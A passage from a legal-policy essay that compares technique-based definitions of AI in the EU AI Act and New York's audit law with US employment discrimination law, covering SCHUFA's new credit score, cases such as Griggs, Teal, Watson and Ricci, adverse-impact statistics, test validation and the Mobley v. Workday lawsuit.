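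The second premise has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Barczentewicz (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, predicted that the EU's original definition would impose significant costs by covering a wide range of software, but that definition was a draft, and the high-risk duties still haven't started. Lobbying is better evidence that firms expect costs. *Klarstellung, dass Regressionsmodelle und vergleichbare statistische Verfahren kein KI-System* (Lobbyregister, 2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, records that in April the Association of German Banks asked that regression models used on their own not count as AI. The association sent its request to the finance and digital ministries, and then to the chancellery. If the request succeeds, banks won't need to change these models to fall outside the definition.

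Switching is technically easy for a questionnaire, as the 90 answer combinations show, but other laws can restrict it. Germany's data-protection act required credit scores to use a scientifically recognised mathematical-statistical method (Blasek, 2025). A German credit agency could therefore move from boosted trees to regression, but not to points that its managers had guessed. Firms may also have a reason to keep old systems as they are, because the EU's exemption lasts only until they change the design significantly.

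The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the duties cost more than the switch. If version C keeps staff much longer than a cruder card would, an audit may be cheaper for the chain than switching.

### SCHUFA's new score

A possible real example is the score that SCHUFA, the German credit agency from the EU court case, introduced on 17 March 2026. SCHUFA awards between 100 and 999 points on twelve criteria, and people can add up the score themselves. The old method used about 250 pieces of data, according to Huertas (2026) in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Someone with no missed payments on file gets 264 points for that alone. Someone who has just settled a debt gets 100, rising to 152 after two years.

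The change is also rare evidence of how closely a short table can follow a complex model in practice. SCHUFA told its customers that 83% of people would stay in the same score class, while 9% would move up and 8% down. If that held for all 68 million people on its files, more than 11 million would change class. Not all of them would get a different decision, because a lender's cut-off may not fall between their old and new classes.

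SCHUFA replaced a complicated score with a simple points table shortly before costly AI duties were due to start, but the evidence suggests it had reasons other than avoiding them. SCHUFA cites a demand for transparency and changes in how people borrow, such as the growth of very small loans. Huertas attributes the reform to EU rulings on data protection, which had made the old secrecy hard to defend. Those rulings apply because of how lenders use the score, so they still bind SCHUFA under the simpler formula, although the required explanation is now easier to give.

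SCHUFA's lobbying supports the same conclusion. Lobbyregister's *SCHUFA Holding AG* (2026) lists three legislative aims, on the German scoring law, consumer credit and how long agencies may keep data. None concerns the definition of AI, although SCHUFA also belongs to 20 associations that may lobby on other issues.

It is also unclear whether the new score would have escaped the AI Act. On its page about scoring methods, SCHUFA says it uses logistic regression and gradient tree boosting, both of which "learn on the basis of examples". It doesn't specify which produced the new points, but a computer probably fitted the points. That would make the score a version B, with the same unclear status.

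The complex models also remain available. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, recounts that reporters from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found SCHUFA still offers other scores alongside the new one, including one for mortgages, and that some of these are more complex. Firms can also keep using the old industry scores until the end of 2028. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25% of firms have switched, and about 50% are expected to have done so by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before they switch. A firm trying to leave the scope of a law by changing its technique would face similar delays.

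SCHUFA is therefore good evidence that a large company can switch to a simple score, but not that companies do so to avoid AI law. The German banks' request shows a motive, and New York's missing audits could reflect either avoidance or ignorance of the law. Proving avoidance would require something like an internal memo, or a group of firms that dropped learned models just as the duties began, and no such evidence has come to light. The closest precedent is the spread of written honesty tests among US employers after Congress restricted lie detectors in 1988.

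### Whether the second-best system is worse

In the 2022 Wired essay *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI*, Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, criticised calls to limit the definition to complex machine learning. She warned that a bad definition might push companies and governments "to use the second-best system. Or third." Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition* links this warning to definitions that are too broad. The incentive to switch systems seems at least as strong when a definition is narrow, since more usable systems fall outside it.

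One could reply that the second-best system may be better for the people it scores. Rudin argued in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that readable models are often just as accurate as opaque ones. If so, a law that led lenders to replace boosted trees with a points card would sacrifice little accuracy and let borrowers check their own scores.

Experience with SCHUFA's card suggests the gain is real but limited. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, collected complaints from the score's first months. One man had more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts, and felt his score of 695 harmed him. Others objected to losing points for moving house or changing providers. Advisers had picked striking cases, so the report can't show how common such problems are. Some of these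 people could at least name the rule they objected to, which is very difficult with an opaque model.

The reply works only if the law pushes firms towards readable models, and a definition based on learning doesn't quite do that. Both cards are readable, but somebody has checked Version B's against what happened to past hires, while the managers may have made up the points on Version A's. New York's law covers Version B but not Version A. An employer that wants to avoid the audit therefore has to stop using its hiring records to set the points, even if those records would have shown that the managers were wrong about weekends.

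## From tests to selection procedures in employment law

US employment law had a similar gap sixty years ago, when scores came from paper tests and employers could instead let supervisors decide. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and Congress included a special rule about tests. By 1988 the law covered almost any method an employer might use to choose between people, and whether the method was a test mattered much less.

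### A five-minute test at Motorola

In July 1963 Leon Myart, a Black man trained to service radios and televisions, applied for a job testing and adjusting TV sets at a Motorola plant near Chicago. He took a five-minute test of general ability. Motorola required a score of 6, recorded a 4 for Myart and didn't hire him. He had scored 6 on the same test at another company nine months earlier, and he scored 7 when a state official gave it to him that September.

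Myart complained to the Illinois Fair Employment Practices Commission. Its hearing examiner decided that he had passed Motorola's test, which was enough to settle the complaint, but also found the test unfair to disadvantaged groups and ordered Motorola to stop using it. Kovarsky (1966), in *The Harlequinesque Motorola Decision and Its Implications*, thought this second finding unnecessary and politically unwise. The commission dropped that finding on review, and the state's highest court later ruled for Motorola because the evidence didn't establish that anyone had falsified his score.

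By then the examiner's order had already changed federal law. Congress was debating the civil rights bill when the order came out, and some senators feared that the bill would stop employers from testing applicants at all. Kovarsky credits the publicity around the order with producing section 703(h) of the act, which lets an employer act on the results of "any professionally developed ability test", provided the test is not "designed, intended or used to discriminate".

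The first of these phrases is a technique-based definition, since it depends on what kind of measure the employer uses and who developed it. Unlike the EU's definition of AI, which imposes duties, it seems to protect the employer. Read literally, it would protect a psychologist's test but not the points card in version A, which a few managers made up. How much it protected employers depended on the word "used", and the courts took seven years to settle that.

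### Duke Power's tests and its diploma rule

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The case concerned a Duke Power generating station in North Carolina that had five departments. Until Title VII took effect on 2 July 1965, the company employed Black workers there only in the Labor department, where the highest-paid jobs paid less than the lowest-paid jobs in the other four.

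The company had required a high-school diploma for hiring into those four departments since 1955. In 1965 it opened them to workers from Labor, but only to those with a diploma. On the day the act took effect, the company also began requiring new hires for departments other than Labor to pass two commercial tests, the Wonderlic test of general intelligence and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. Soon afterward, existing employees without a diploma could transfer by passing both tests. Duke Power set the cut-offs near the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed.

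Both requirements excluded far more Black workers than white workers. In 1960, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett.

The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, and Duke Power had paid two-thirds of the tuition for workers who wanted to finish high school. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this but ruled against the company. It held that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer shows that they relate to the job. This rule on adverse impact, which courts usually call disparate impact, applies when a requirement that is neutral on its face selects a substantially smaller share of a protected group.

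Duke Power couldn't show that its requirements related to the jobs, because it had never seriously studied whether they did. A vice president testified that the company thought the requirements would generally improve the workforce. Yet white employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule were still doing their jobs well and winning promotions.

The company also relied on section 703(h), so the Court examined how the Senate had come to adopt it. Senator John Tower of Texas had first proposed a looser version, which opponents said would allow any test that professionals had designed, "whether it was a good test or not". The Senate rejected that version and adopted a reworded one two days later. The Court concluded that section 703(h) protects only job-related tests and therefore did not protect Duke Power.

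The Court added in a footnote that section 703(h) doesn't apply to the diploma rule, because a diploma isn't a test. This didn't change the result. The Court held the rule to the same standard as two standardised tests, even though a diploma requirement is about the simplest rule-based filter an employer can write, with one question and no arithmetic.

### How "test" became "selection procedure"

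The agencies that enforced the law took longer to stop thinking in terms of tests. In 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, issued guidelines on "employment testing procedures", mainly to explain section 703(h). In them, the EEOC warned that a test wasn't acceptable merely because a self-described expert had prepared it.

The EEOC's 1970 guidelines had "selection procedures" in the title, but most of their requirements still applied to a "test", which the EEOC defined as any paper-and-pencil or performance measure used as a basis for an employment decision. The definition also covered "formal, scored, quantified or standardized" techniques. The managers' points card would have fitted that description, but a supervisor's unscored chat with an applicant would not have, even if it covered the same four things.

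Other federal agencies had guidelines of their own. According to Miner and Miner's *Analysis of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, the agencies spent nearly six years trying to agree on one text before four of them published it in August 1978. That text, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), is still in force in the Code of Federal Regulations.

The 1978 guidelines apply to a "selection procedure", which means any measure, combination of measures or procedure that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. Examples include traditional paper tests, training programmes, probation periods, work-experience requirements, casual interviews and unscored application forms. The agencies confirm in *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of questions and answers, that the guidelines aren't limited to written tests.

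One of their examples applies the functional test to college placement offices. The guidelines cover an office that refers some students to an employer and turns others away, because it is selecting among them. They don't cover an office that refers everyone who is interested, even if it lends the employer a room and tells students about the jobs.

The agencies still considered technique when deciding what an employer must do. If a scored procedure has an adverse impact, they generally expect validation, meaning evidence that the score measures or predicts something the job requires. If an unscored procedure has one, the employer can remove the impact, convert the procedure into a scored one and validate that, or justify the procedure in another way that federal law allows. Leaving a procedure unscored therefore doesn't free an employer from having to justify it, although the evidence needed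 may be different. Canada's directive on automated decisions similarly combines a wide scope with duties that partly depend on the system.

A functional definition also still applies when selection methods change. *Employee Selection Procedures*, a question-and-answer page from OFCCP, the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, gives almost the same definition. Its examples include aptitude tests and interviews, and one question is about games and video submissions that employers assess with AI.

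The 1978 definition of a selection procedure covers all four versions of the retail chain's software, and it also covers a manager reading the applications without software.

### A fair total doesn't excuse an unfair step

Many employers select people in stages, and a later stage can offset the effects of an earlier one. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a state agency that required candidates for permanent supervisor jobs to pass a written exam before being considered further. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees had done the job provisionally for almost two years but failed the exam.

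The agency had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the exam's effect on Black candidates, who scored an average of 6.7 points lower than white candidates. The U.S. Supreme Court heard the pass figures at oral argument, and its opinion includes the promotion figures.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate as a share of white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
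| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 68% |
| Won promotion | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 170% |

The ratio of the pass rates fell short of the 80% that federal agencies use as a rule of thumb. But about a month before the trial, the agency promoted a much larger share of the Black candidates who had passed than of the white ones. It argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, by five votes to four. The majority held that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, and that promoting other Black employees did not make Teal any better off. The agency still had to show that the exam was related to the job. The majority also rejected a defence under section 703(h), because an employer that excludes people with a test unrelated to the job is using it to discriminate, even if it later compensates for the effect.

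Justice Lewis Powell objected in dissent that the employees had proved their case with figures for a group, then tried to stop the employer from answering with figures for the same group. He had a point about the logic of the proof. But the dissent's rule would let an employer keep a useless exam indefinitely, to the detriment of the people who failed it, as long as the employer offset the exam's effect on the group later in the selection process.

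*Teal* affects employers that combine techniques. Suppose, as in the earlier example, a hand-written filter lets through 50 of 500 women and 150 of 500 men, but the language model then picks 10 women and 10 men, so the final selection rate is 2% for both groups. A woman whom the filter rejected could still challenge the filter under *Teal*, and it wouldn't matter that the filter learned nothing from data. She might have to sue on her own, though, because under the 1978 guidelines the agencies usually won't act if the whole process has no adverse impact.

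### Clara Watson and the bank without a test

*Griggs* and *Teal* both involved fixed requirements, but the Fort Worth Bank and Trust had no formal criteria for the promotions it denied Clara Watson. Watson, who was Black, joined the bank in 1973 and became a teller in 1976. In 1980 and 1981 she applied for four supervisory jobs, and the bank gave all of them to white candidates. The bank had about 80 employees and left these decisions to supervisors who knew the candidates and the work. All the supervisors who turned her down were white, and one testified that "fifty or a hundred things" might affect such a decision.

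The trial court treated Watson's claim as one of intentional discrimination. The bank gave a legitimate reason for each choice, she couldn't prove the reasons were pretexts, and she lost. On appeal she argued that the trial court should also have considered adverse impact, as in *Griggs*. The appeals court refused, because its earlier decisions allowed plaintiffs to challenge discretionary promotions only as intentional discrimination.

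This created a gap based on technique, because employers had to justify the adverse impact of a test but not that of supervisors' judgment, even if both turned away the same people.

In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part agreed that subjective selection systems were not exempt from the rule in *Griggs*. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court, imagined that Duke Power, the employer in *Griggs*, had kept its diploma rule and its tests but added brief interviews. The whole system could then have counted as subjective. If subjective systems were exempt, the company would "remain free to give such tests almost as much weight as it chose", as long as it didn't make them absolutely decisive. An exemption this easy to obtain might effectively abolish the *Griggs* rule.

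O'Connor also argued that unchecked judgment can have the same effects as deliberate discrimination, and that a law against deliberate discrimination doesn't deal with stereotypes supervisors hold without realising it. Somebody at the bank had apparently told Watson that a teller's job involved "a lot of money" for Black people to count. The Court thought such remarks might not prove intent but did suggest a lingering problem.

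The argument about avoidance rested on a hypothetical, and the majority named no employer that had added interviews for this purpose. In a separate opinion, Justice Harry Blackmun quoted a 1985 law-journal article reporting that litigation had led employers to use fewer tests and more subjective methods. This is some evidence that employers switched, but he quoted only one sentence, which gave no figures.

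### The worry about quotas

The bank and the federal government, which supported it, warned that the wider rule would backfire. An employer can often defend a test by showing that it predicts performance. It is harder to show that a supervisor's impression of someone's loyalty, tact or common sense does so, and success in some of the jobs that need these qualities is hard to measure. Employers who couldn't defend their judgments in court might secretly hire by quota so that nobody could show a disparity.

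O'Connor took this seriously, partly because Title VII says that it doesn't require employers to give any group preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. In a part of the opinion that only three other justices joined, she answered the worry by making claims harder to win:

- The employee must identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, even where the employer mixes tests with judgment.
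- The employee's statistics must be strong enough to show that the practice caused it.
- The employer has to produce evidence of a legitimate business reason, but the final burden of proof stays with the employee.
- An employee who proposes a less harmful alternative must reckon with its cost.

O'Connor added that employers don't always need a formal validation study, even to defend a test, and that they would often find it easier to show that judgment was related to the job than to show that a test was.

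Blackmun, joined by two colleagues, accepted the wider scope but argued that this part contradicted earlier cases, in which the employer had to prove its justification. He also warned that if vague judgment is easier to defend than carefully chosen criteria, employers will give up the criteria. New York City's audit law similarly gives employers a reason to stop using their hiring records to set points.

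Blackmun's position seems better. The American Psychological Association had told the Court that researchers can examine subjective assessments with the same methods they use for tests, so the claim that employers could not defend such assessments was exaggerated. Watson's own case shows why evidence was worth asking for. The bank had chosen one white candidate partly for his greater supervisory experience, and six months later it rated his performance as only "close to being 'competent'".

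A wide scope might not have helped Watson much. A friend-of-the-court brief, *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust Brief Amici Curiae*, supported the wider rule but pointed out that only one other Black employee had applied for promotions that went to white candidates. The two had been refused five times in total, too few to establish a pattern. The Court left open whether the numbers were large enough and sent the case back. Software that scores thousands of applicants produces much better statistical evidence.

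### Wards Cove and the 1991 act

*Watson* extended disparate impact law to subjective employment practices but potentially made it harder for employees to use. *The Changing Face of Disparate Impact Analysis*, an article from the period, called the extension ill-advised and argued that disparate impact theory as a whole was in retreat. In 2026, Colorado similarly covered more kinds of computation but dropped the heavier duties.

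The Supreme Court soon retreated in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), where a majority adopted much of O'Connor's approach. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had shown that most cannery workers were not white while most people in the other jobs were. The Court held that these figures weren't enough without a specific practice that caused the disparity, and that the employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, not prove it.

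Congress reversed the second holding with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that calls for a much weaker rule, sets out the resulting steps. The employee must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

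The requirement to identify a particular practice survived, with an exception for decision-making processes whose elements can't be separated for analysis. An applicant who challenges a tool that uses boosted trees or a language model might need that exception if a court expected her to say which of the tool's thousands of internal steps caused the disparity, though the more natural reading is that the whole tool is one practice. With a points card, she can challenge only the points for weekends.

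Nothing in the 1991 act brought back a distinction between tests and judgment.

### How far Watson applies to scoring software

O'Connor's example of Duke Power adding interviews is closer to the influence threshold than to the gap between techniques. The employer still relies on its tests but can say that a person decided. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer can often avoid the audit in much the same way, by giving an interview at least as much weight as the score.

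Another argument by Watson's lawyers fits the present gap better. They said that employers would replace tests with subjective criteria that had nearly the same effects. The same reasoning applies to replacing one score with another, which is easier. A chain that replaced software with supervisors would have to pay people to read thousands of applications, but if it replaced decision trees with a points card, it could keep rejecting most of the same applicants automatically.

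The worry about quotas is also weaker here. The bank's best argument was that it couldn't easily validate a supervisor's impressions. But a points card gives the same answers the same score every time, so the chain can run last year's applications through it and see whom it rejects. Version A is essentially the managers' hunch in writing. If employment law can cover the hunch, it is hard to see why a law on scoring should not cover the written version.

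But *Watson* is more useful as an argument to legislators than to judges. The Court could read the statute broadly because it already prohibited employers from classifying applicants "in any way" that deprived them of opportunities because of race or sex. A European court does not have that freedom with the AI Act, because recital 12 says that the definition of an AI system should not cover systems based on rules defined solely by people.

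Title VII doesn't require an employer to justify a procedure until someone shows a disparity, so a wide scope places little burden on most employers. The AI Act's high-risk duties, by contrast, apply before anyone has shown harm. *Watson* is therefore a good reason to apply a ban on discrimination to points cards, but a weaker reason to put every points card through the same advance checks as a neural network.

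Title VII already covers points cards, which partly supports an employer who might argue that Ruth doesn't need an AI law as well. If the card rejects far more women than men, she can bring the same kind of claim as Willie Griggs. But if she lost the job because the chain's records list two abandoned jobs when there was only one, Title VII doesn't entitle her to an explanation or a correction, because the mistake has nothing to do with her sex or race.

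## Adverse impact and validation of scored tests

If Ruth thinks the managers' points card rejects far more women than men, she can sue the chain under Title VII. Her case then goes through the three steps of the 1991 act: whether the card has an adverse impact, whether it is job-related, and whether there is a less discriminatory alternative.

Ruth would go through the same steps if the chain used boosted trees or a language model. Each side would have to prove the same things, though the technique may change what evidence is available.

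### New Haven's captains' exam

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams to choose new fire captains and lieutenants. White candidates did much better than the others, both sides threatened to sue, and the city threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed then sued the city, and the Supreme Court decided their case in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

The Supreme Court gave these figures for the 41 candidates who took the captains' exam. The ratios compare each group's rate with the white rate.

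| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Passed | 16 (64%) | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| Ratio of pass rates | | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Scored high enough for immediate promotion | 7 (28%) | 0 | 2 (25%) |
| Ratio of promotion-eligible rates | | 0 | 0.89 |

The exam in *Teal* failed the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. For Black candidates, the ratio is 37.5 divided by 64, or 0.59, well below 0.8.

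A significance test asks how easily luck could have produced the gap. Of the 33 white and Black candidates, 19 passed. Imagine writing "pass" on 19 slips of paper and "fail" on 14, shuffling them, and dealing eight to the Black candidates. The chance that exactly *k* of those eight say "pass" is

*P*(*k*) = C(19, *k*) × C(14, 8 − *k*) / C(33, 8)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Adding up the results for 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 18%. With the equally unlikely results in the other direction, it comes to 24%. This calculation is called Fisher's exact test. Courts usually want a figure below about 5%, so the captains' exam shows adverse impact by the four-fifths rule but not by the significance test.

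The two measures disagree because eight people is a very small group. If one more Black candidate had passed, the ratio would have been 0.78, and with two more it would have been 0.98. A ratio doesn't account for the number of people it is based on, whereas a significance test depends heavily on that number.

The lieutenants' exam had more candidates. According to figures from the law firm Ogletree Deakins, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed. The ratio is slightly worse, at 0.54, but the significance test now gives a p-value of about 10%. When the two exams are combined, 41 of 68 white candidates and 9 of 27 Black candidates passed, and the p-value falls to about 2%. A statistician might find the combined result convincing, but not the result of either exam alone. Combining them is open to objection because they tested for different jobs, though the same consultants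 wrote both for the same fire department.

With large numbers, the measures can conflict in the opposite direction. If software screens 10,000 men and 10,000 women and passes 50% of the men and 47% of the women, the ratio is 0.94, well above four-fifths. Yet chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tries. Under the 1978 federal guidelines on selection procedures, agencies may disregard a low ratio based on a few people, and may find adverse impact at a higher ratio if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Employers with automated tools will more often face the second situation, a high ratio with a significant difference. A 3-point gap may matter little to any one applicant, but in this example it means that 300 fewer women pass.

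In *Ricci*, nobody disputed that the gaps were large enough for the first step, not even the firefighters who wanted the results to stand.

### Moving the cut-off

New Haven's exam had two cut-offs, which affected the groups differently. Candidates needed 70 to pass, but the city charter's "rule of three" also required the city to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers. With seven vacancies for captain, only nine people were eligible for immediate promotion. At the pass mark, Black and Hispanic candidates had the same adverse impact ratio, 0.59. With the same exam and answers, the higher effective cut-off raised the Hispanic ratio to 0.89 and lowered the Black ratio to zero.

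With so few candidates, some of that is luck. Invented figures show the general pattern more clearly. Suppose men average 50 points on a test and women average 45, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of people score within 10 points of their group's average.

| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 93% | 84% | 0.90 |
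| 40 | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 60 | 16% | 7% | 0.42 |

The same test passes the four-fifths rule with a cut-off of 40 and fails it badly with a cut-off of 60. Whether a scoring formula has adverse impact therefore depends on how the employer uses it. A vendor that tests its formula with a low cut-off learns little about the formula's impact when a customer interviews only the top 5%.

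The first row also shows a weakness of the rule. With a cut-off of 35, the ratio satisfies the rule, but the test rejects 16% of women and 7% of men, so women are more than twice as likely to be rejected.

An employer can lower its cut-off for everyone, as the state agency in *Teal* did, but then it needs another way to choose among the larger number who pass. The 1991 act prohibits employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

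### Three ways to validate a score

At the second step, the employer's best evidence is usually a validation study. The 1978 guidelines recognise three kinds of validity. The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the government on the law, quotes the guidelines' definitions of them in its 2026 opinion.

**Content validity** means that the test is a representative sample of important parts of the job. New Haven's consultants tried to achieve this by interviewing serving captains and lieutenants, riding along with them on duty, giving them questionnaires about their tasks, and writing questions from the department's manuals and training materials. The retail chain could ask applicants to work a till and deal with an actor playing an angry customer. Its statement about finishing a job when nobody checks would be harder to defend on this basis, because agreeing with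 a statement isn't part of a shop assistant's work.

**Criterion-related validity** means that scores are statistically related to a measure of how people do in the job, called the criterion. The chain could score 200 new hires without using the scores to choose them, then check who is still there after three months. If 60 of the 100 with the higher scores have stayed, and 45 of the 100 with the lower scores, the correlation is about 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That correlation is weak, but it narrowly meets the 5% significance level that the guidelines generally require.

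Versions B and C, the fitted card and the boosted trees, start with an advantage here because a computer chose their numbers to predict who would stay. But a model nearly always fits the records it learned from better than it predicts new cases, so the chain needs to check both versions on people who weren't in those records. The managers wrote version A without any data, but they could collect some now and check it the same way.

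**Construct validity** means that the test measures a trait, such as conscientiousness, and that the trait matters for doing the job well. The chain would have to show that people who agree with its statement are more conscientious, perhaps by comparing their answers with an established questionnaire, and that conscientious people make better shop assistants. This is usually the hardest kind of validity to prove, and many personality tests depend on it.

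None of these methods requires the employer to examine the formula. In a criterion study, a researcher compares scores with later job performance, which doesn't require knowing how the software produced the scores. An opaque model can therefore pass such a study even when a readable scorecard fails.

### What was wrong with Albemarle's study

The Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) shows that a poor validation study is not enough to justify a test. Albemarle, which ran a paper mill in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its skilled jobs. The tests were the Beta and the Wonderlic, which supposedly measured non-verbal intelligence and verbal ability, respectively. Black employees sued. According to the Court, the company hired an industrial psychologist to study the tests only on the eve of the trial. He spent half a day at the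 plant and left its managers to carry out the study without him.

They compared current employees' test scores with supervisors' rankings. The Court found four main faults:

- The results were patchy. Beta scores were significantly related to the rankings in only three lines of work. The Wonderlic had two supposedly interchangeable forms, but in four groups of jobs only one of them was related to the rankings.
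- Supervisors had compared pairs of workers and picked the one who did the "better job", without any definition of better. Nobody could tell what they had actually judged.
- Most of the workers studied were near the top of their lines of promotion, whereas the company used the tests on people starting at the bottom.
- Those workers were experienced and white. Many applicants were young, inexperienced and Black.

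Syracuse University's *Notes on Albemarle Paper v. Moody and Washington v. Davis* add that the company grouped jobs by how close they were in the line of promotion, without analysing which skills each job needed. Without that analysis, there was little reason to think that evidence about one job applied to another.

These faults are easy to repeat with newer tools. A vendor may train its model on managers' performance ratings, which can be as vague as the Albemarle supervisors' rankings, or validate it on a bank's office staff and then sell it to a shop. Whether someone is still in the job after three months is a better criterion in that anybody can check it, but it favors people who have no better offers as well as people who work hard.

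### The less discriminatory alternative

New Haven counted the written exam for 60% of a candidate's total and an oral exam for 40%, as its contract with the firefighters' union required. A witness had suggested that weights of 30% and 70% would have let the city consider two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. The city argued that it might have lost a lawsuit from Black candidates because it had not used those weights.

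The Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Nobody had shown that the new weights would identify good officers equally well, and the Court presumed that the city and the union had a rational reason for the old ones. It held that an employer can't throw out test results because of race unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large gap in pass rates is only the first step in establishing that liability. New Haven would also have needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that an equally good alternative existed.

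Scoring software makes alternatives much easier to find. The chain could reduce the points for weekends from 10 to 5, run last year's applications through the new card and count how many more women pass. If it has data on who stayed, it can also check whether the new card predicts this less accurately. Marx, Calmon and Ustun's finding that nearly equally accurate models can disagree about many people suggests that such searches will often find an alternative.

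*Ricci* allows an employer to consider, while it is designing a test, how to give everyone a fair opportunity. But changing the card after seeing which applicants passed is closer to what New Haven did, so the chain has good reason to compare several cards before it scores anyone.

### A fire department, a rental chain and Target

In July 1995, more than 26,000 people took a written exam to become Chicago firefighters. The city set a cut-off of 89 out of 100 and chose candidates at random from those who met it. Applicants who scored between 65 and 88 passed but were told not to expect a call. In *Lewis v. City of Chicago*, the city conceded that the cut-off had a severe disparate impact on Black applicants. It defended the cut-off as a business necessity but lost at trial.

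On appeal the city argued that the applicants had missed the 300-day deadline for filing a charge with the EEOC, counting from the day it announced its cut-off. In 2010 the Supreme Court held unanimously that each later use of the cut-off to fill jobs could also violate the law. This matters for software that an employer uses for years, because an applicant rejected in the fifth year can still file a charge even if nobody complained earlier.

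Other laws also apply to scored tests. Rent-A-Center, a furniture and appliance rental chain, gave employees seeking management jobs a set of tests that included 502 questions from the MMPI, a personality inventory that psychologists also use to diagnose mental illness. One question was whether the person saw things or people that others didn't. The company added up "weighted deviations" and refused to consider anyone with more than 12. Three brothers named Karraker exceeded that number and sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which restricts medical examinations at work.

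Rent-A-Center replied that it had used a scoring method for job skills, not a clinical one. A federal appeals court rejected this defence in *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005). The MMPI was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness, and using it could hurt the job prospects of people with such an illness. The test was a medical examination because of what it could reveal, so the company couldn't avoid the law by scoring the answers differently.

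In 2015 Target agreed to pay $2.8 million after an EEOC investigation of three assessments it had used for professional jobs. The EEOC found that the assessments screened out disproportionate numbers of Black, Asian and female applicants and weren't sufficiently related to the jobs. It also found that one assessment, conducted by psychologists, was an unlawful medical examination, and that Target hadn't kept the records needed to measure the effect of its hiring methods. Target had stopped using the assessments by the time it settled. Because of the settlement, no court tested the EEOC's statistics or Target's evidence of validity, so the case is more useful as an example of what an agency can investigate than as a guide to what the law requires.

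### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known current case concerns Workday, a vendor whose software many large companies use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

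Workday argued that it wasn't Derek Mobley's employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of screening out applicants. She wrote that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Her reasoning is close to the Supreme Court's in *Watson* about tests and supervisors.

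She did give some weight to technique, however. She noted that, as Mobley described it, Workday's software did more than mechanically apply employers' own criteria. A vendor whose product only adds up points that managers chose could argue that it isn't the employer's agent. The employer would still be liable for the scorecard, but an applicant would have to sue each employer separately, and Mobley would have had to sue more than 100.

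In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. At a hearing in June 2026 the judge called it "odd" for Workday, a Californian company, to argue that California's civil rights laws didn't apply to it, as Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports. Later that month the court decided that Workday must face the California claims too, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

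These rulings decide who can sue whom and under which laws, but they don't establish that Workday's tools had an adverse impact or were unrelated to the jobs. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, the three steps have barely begun.

### Why few applicants get this far

Title VII causes delay because an employer doesn't have to justify a test until someone shows a disparity. Chicago's applicants took their exam in 1995 and were still arguing about a filing deadline in 2010. By the time a court orders a remedy, most of the people affected have had to find other work.

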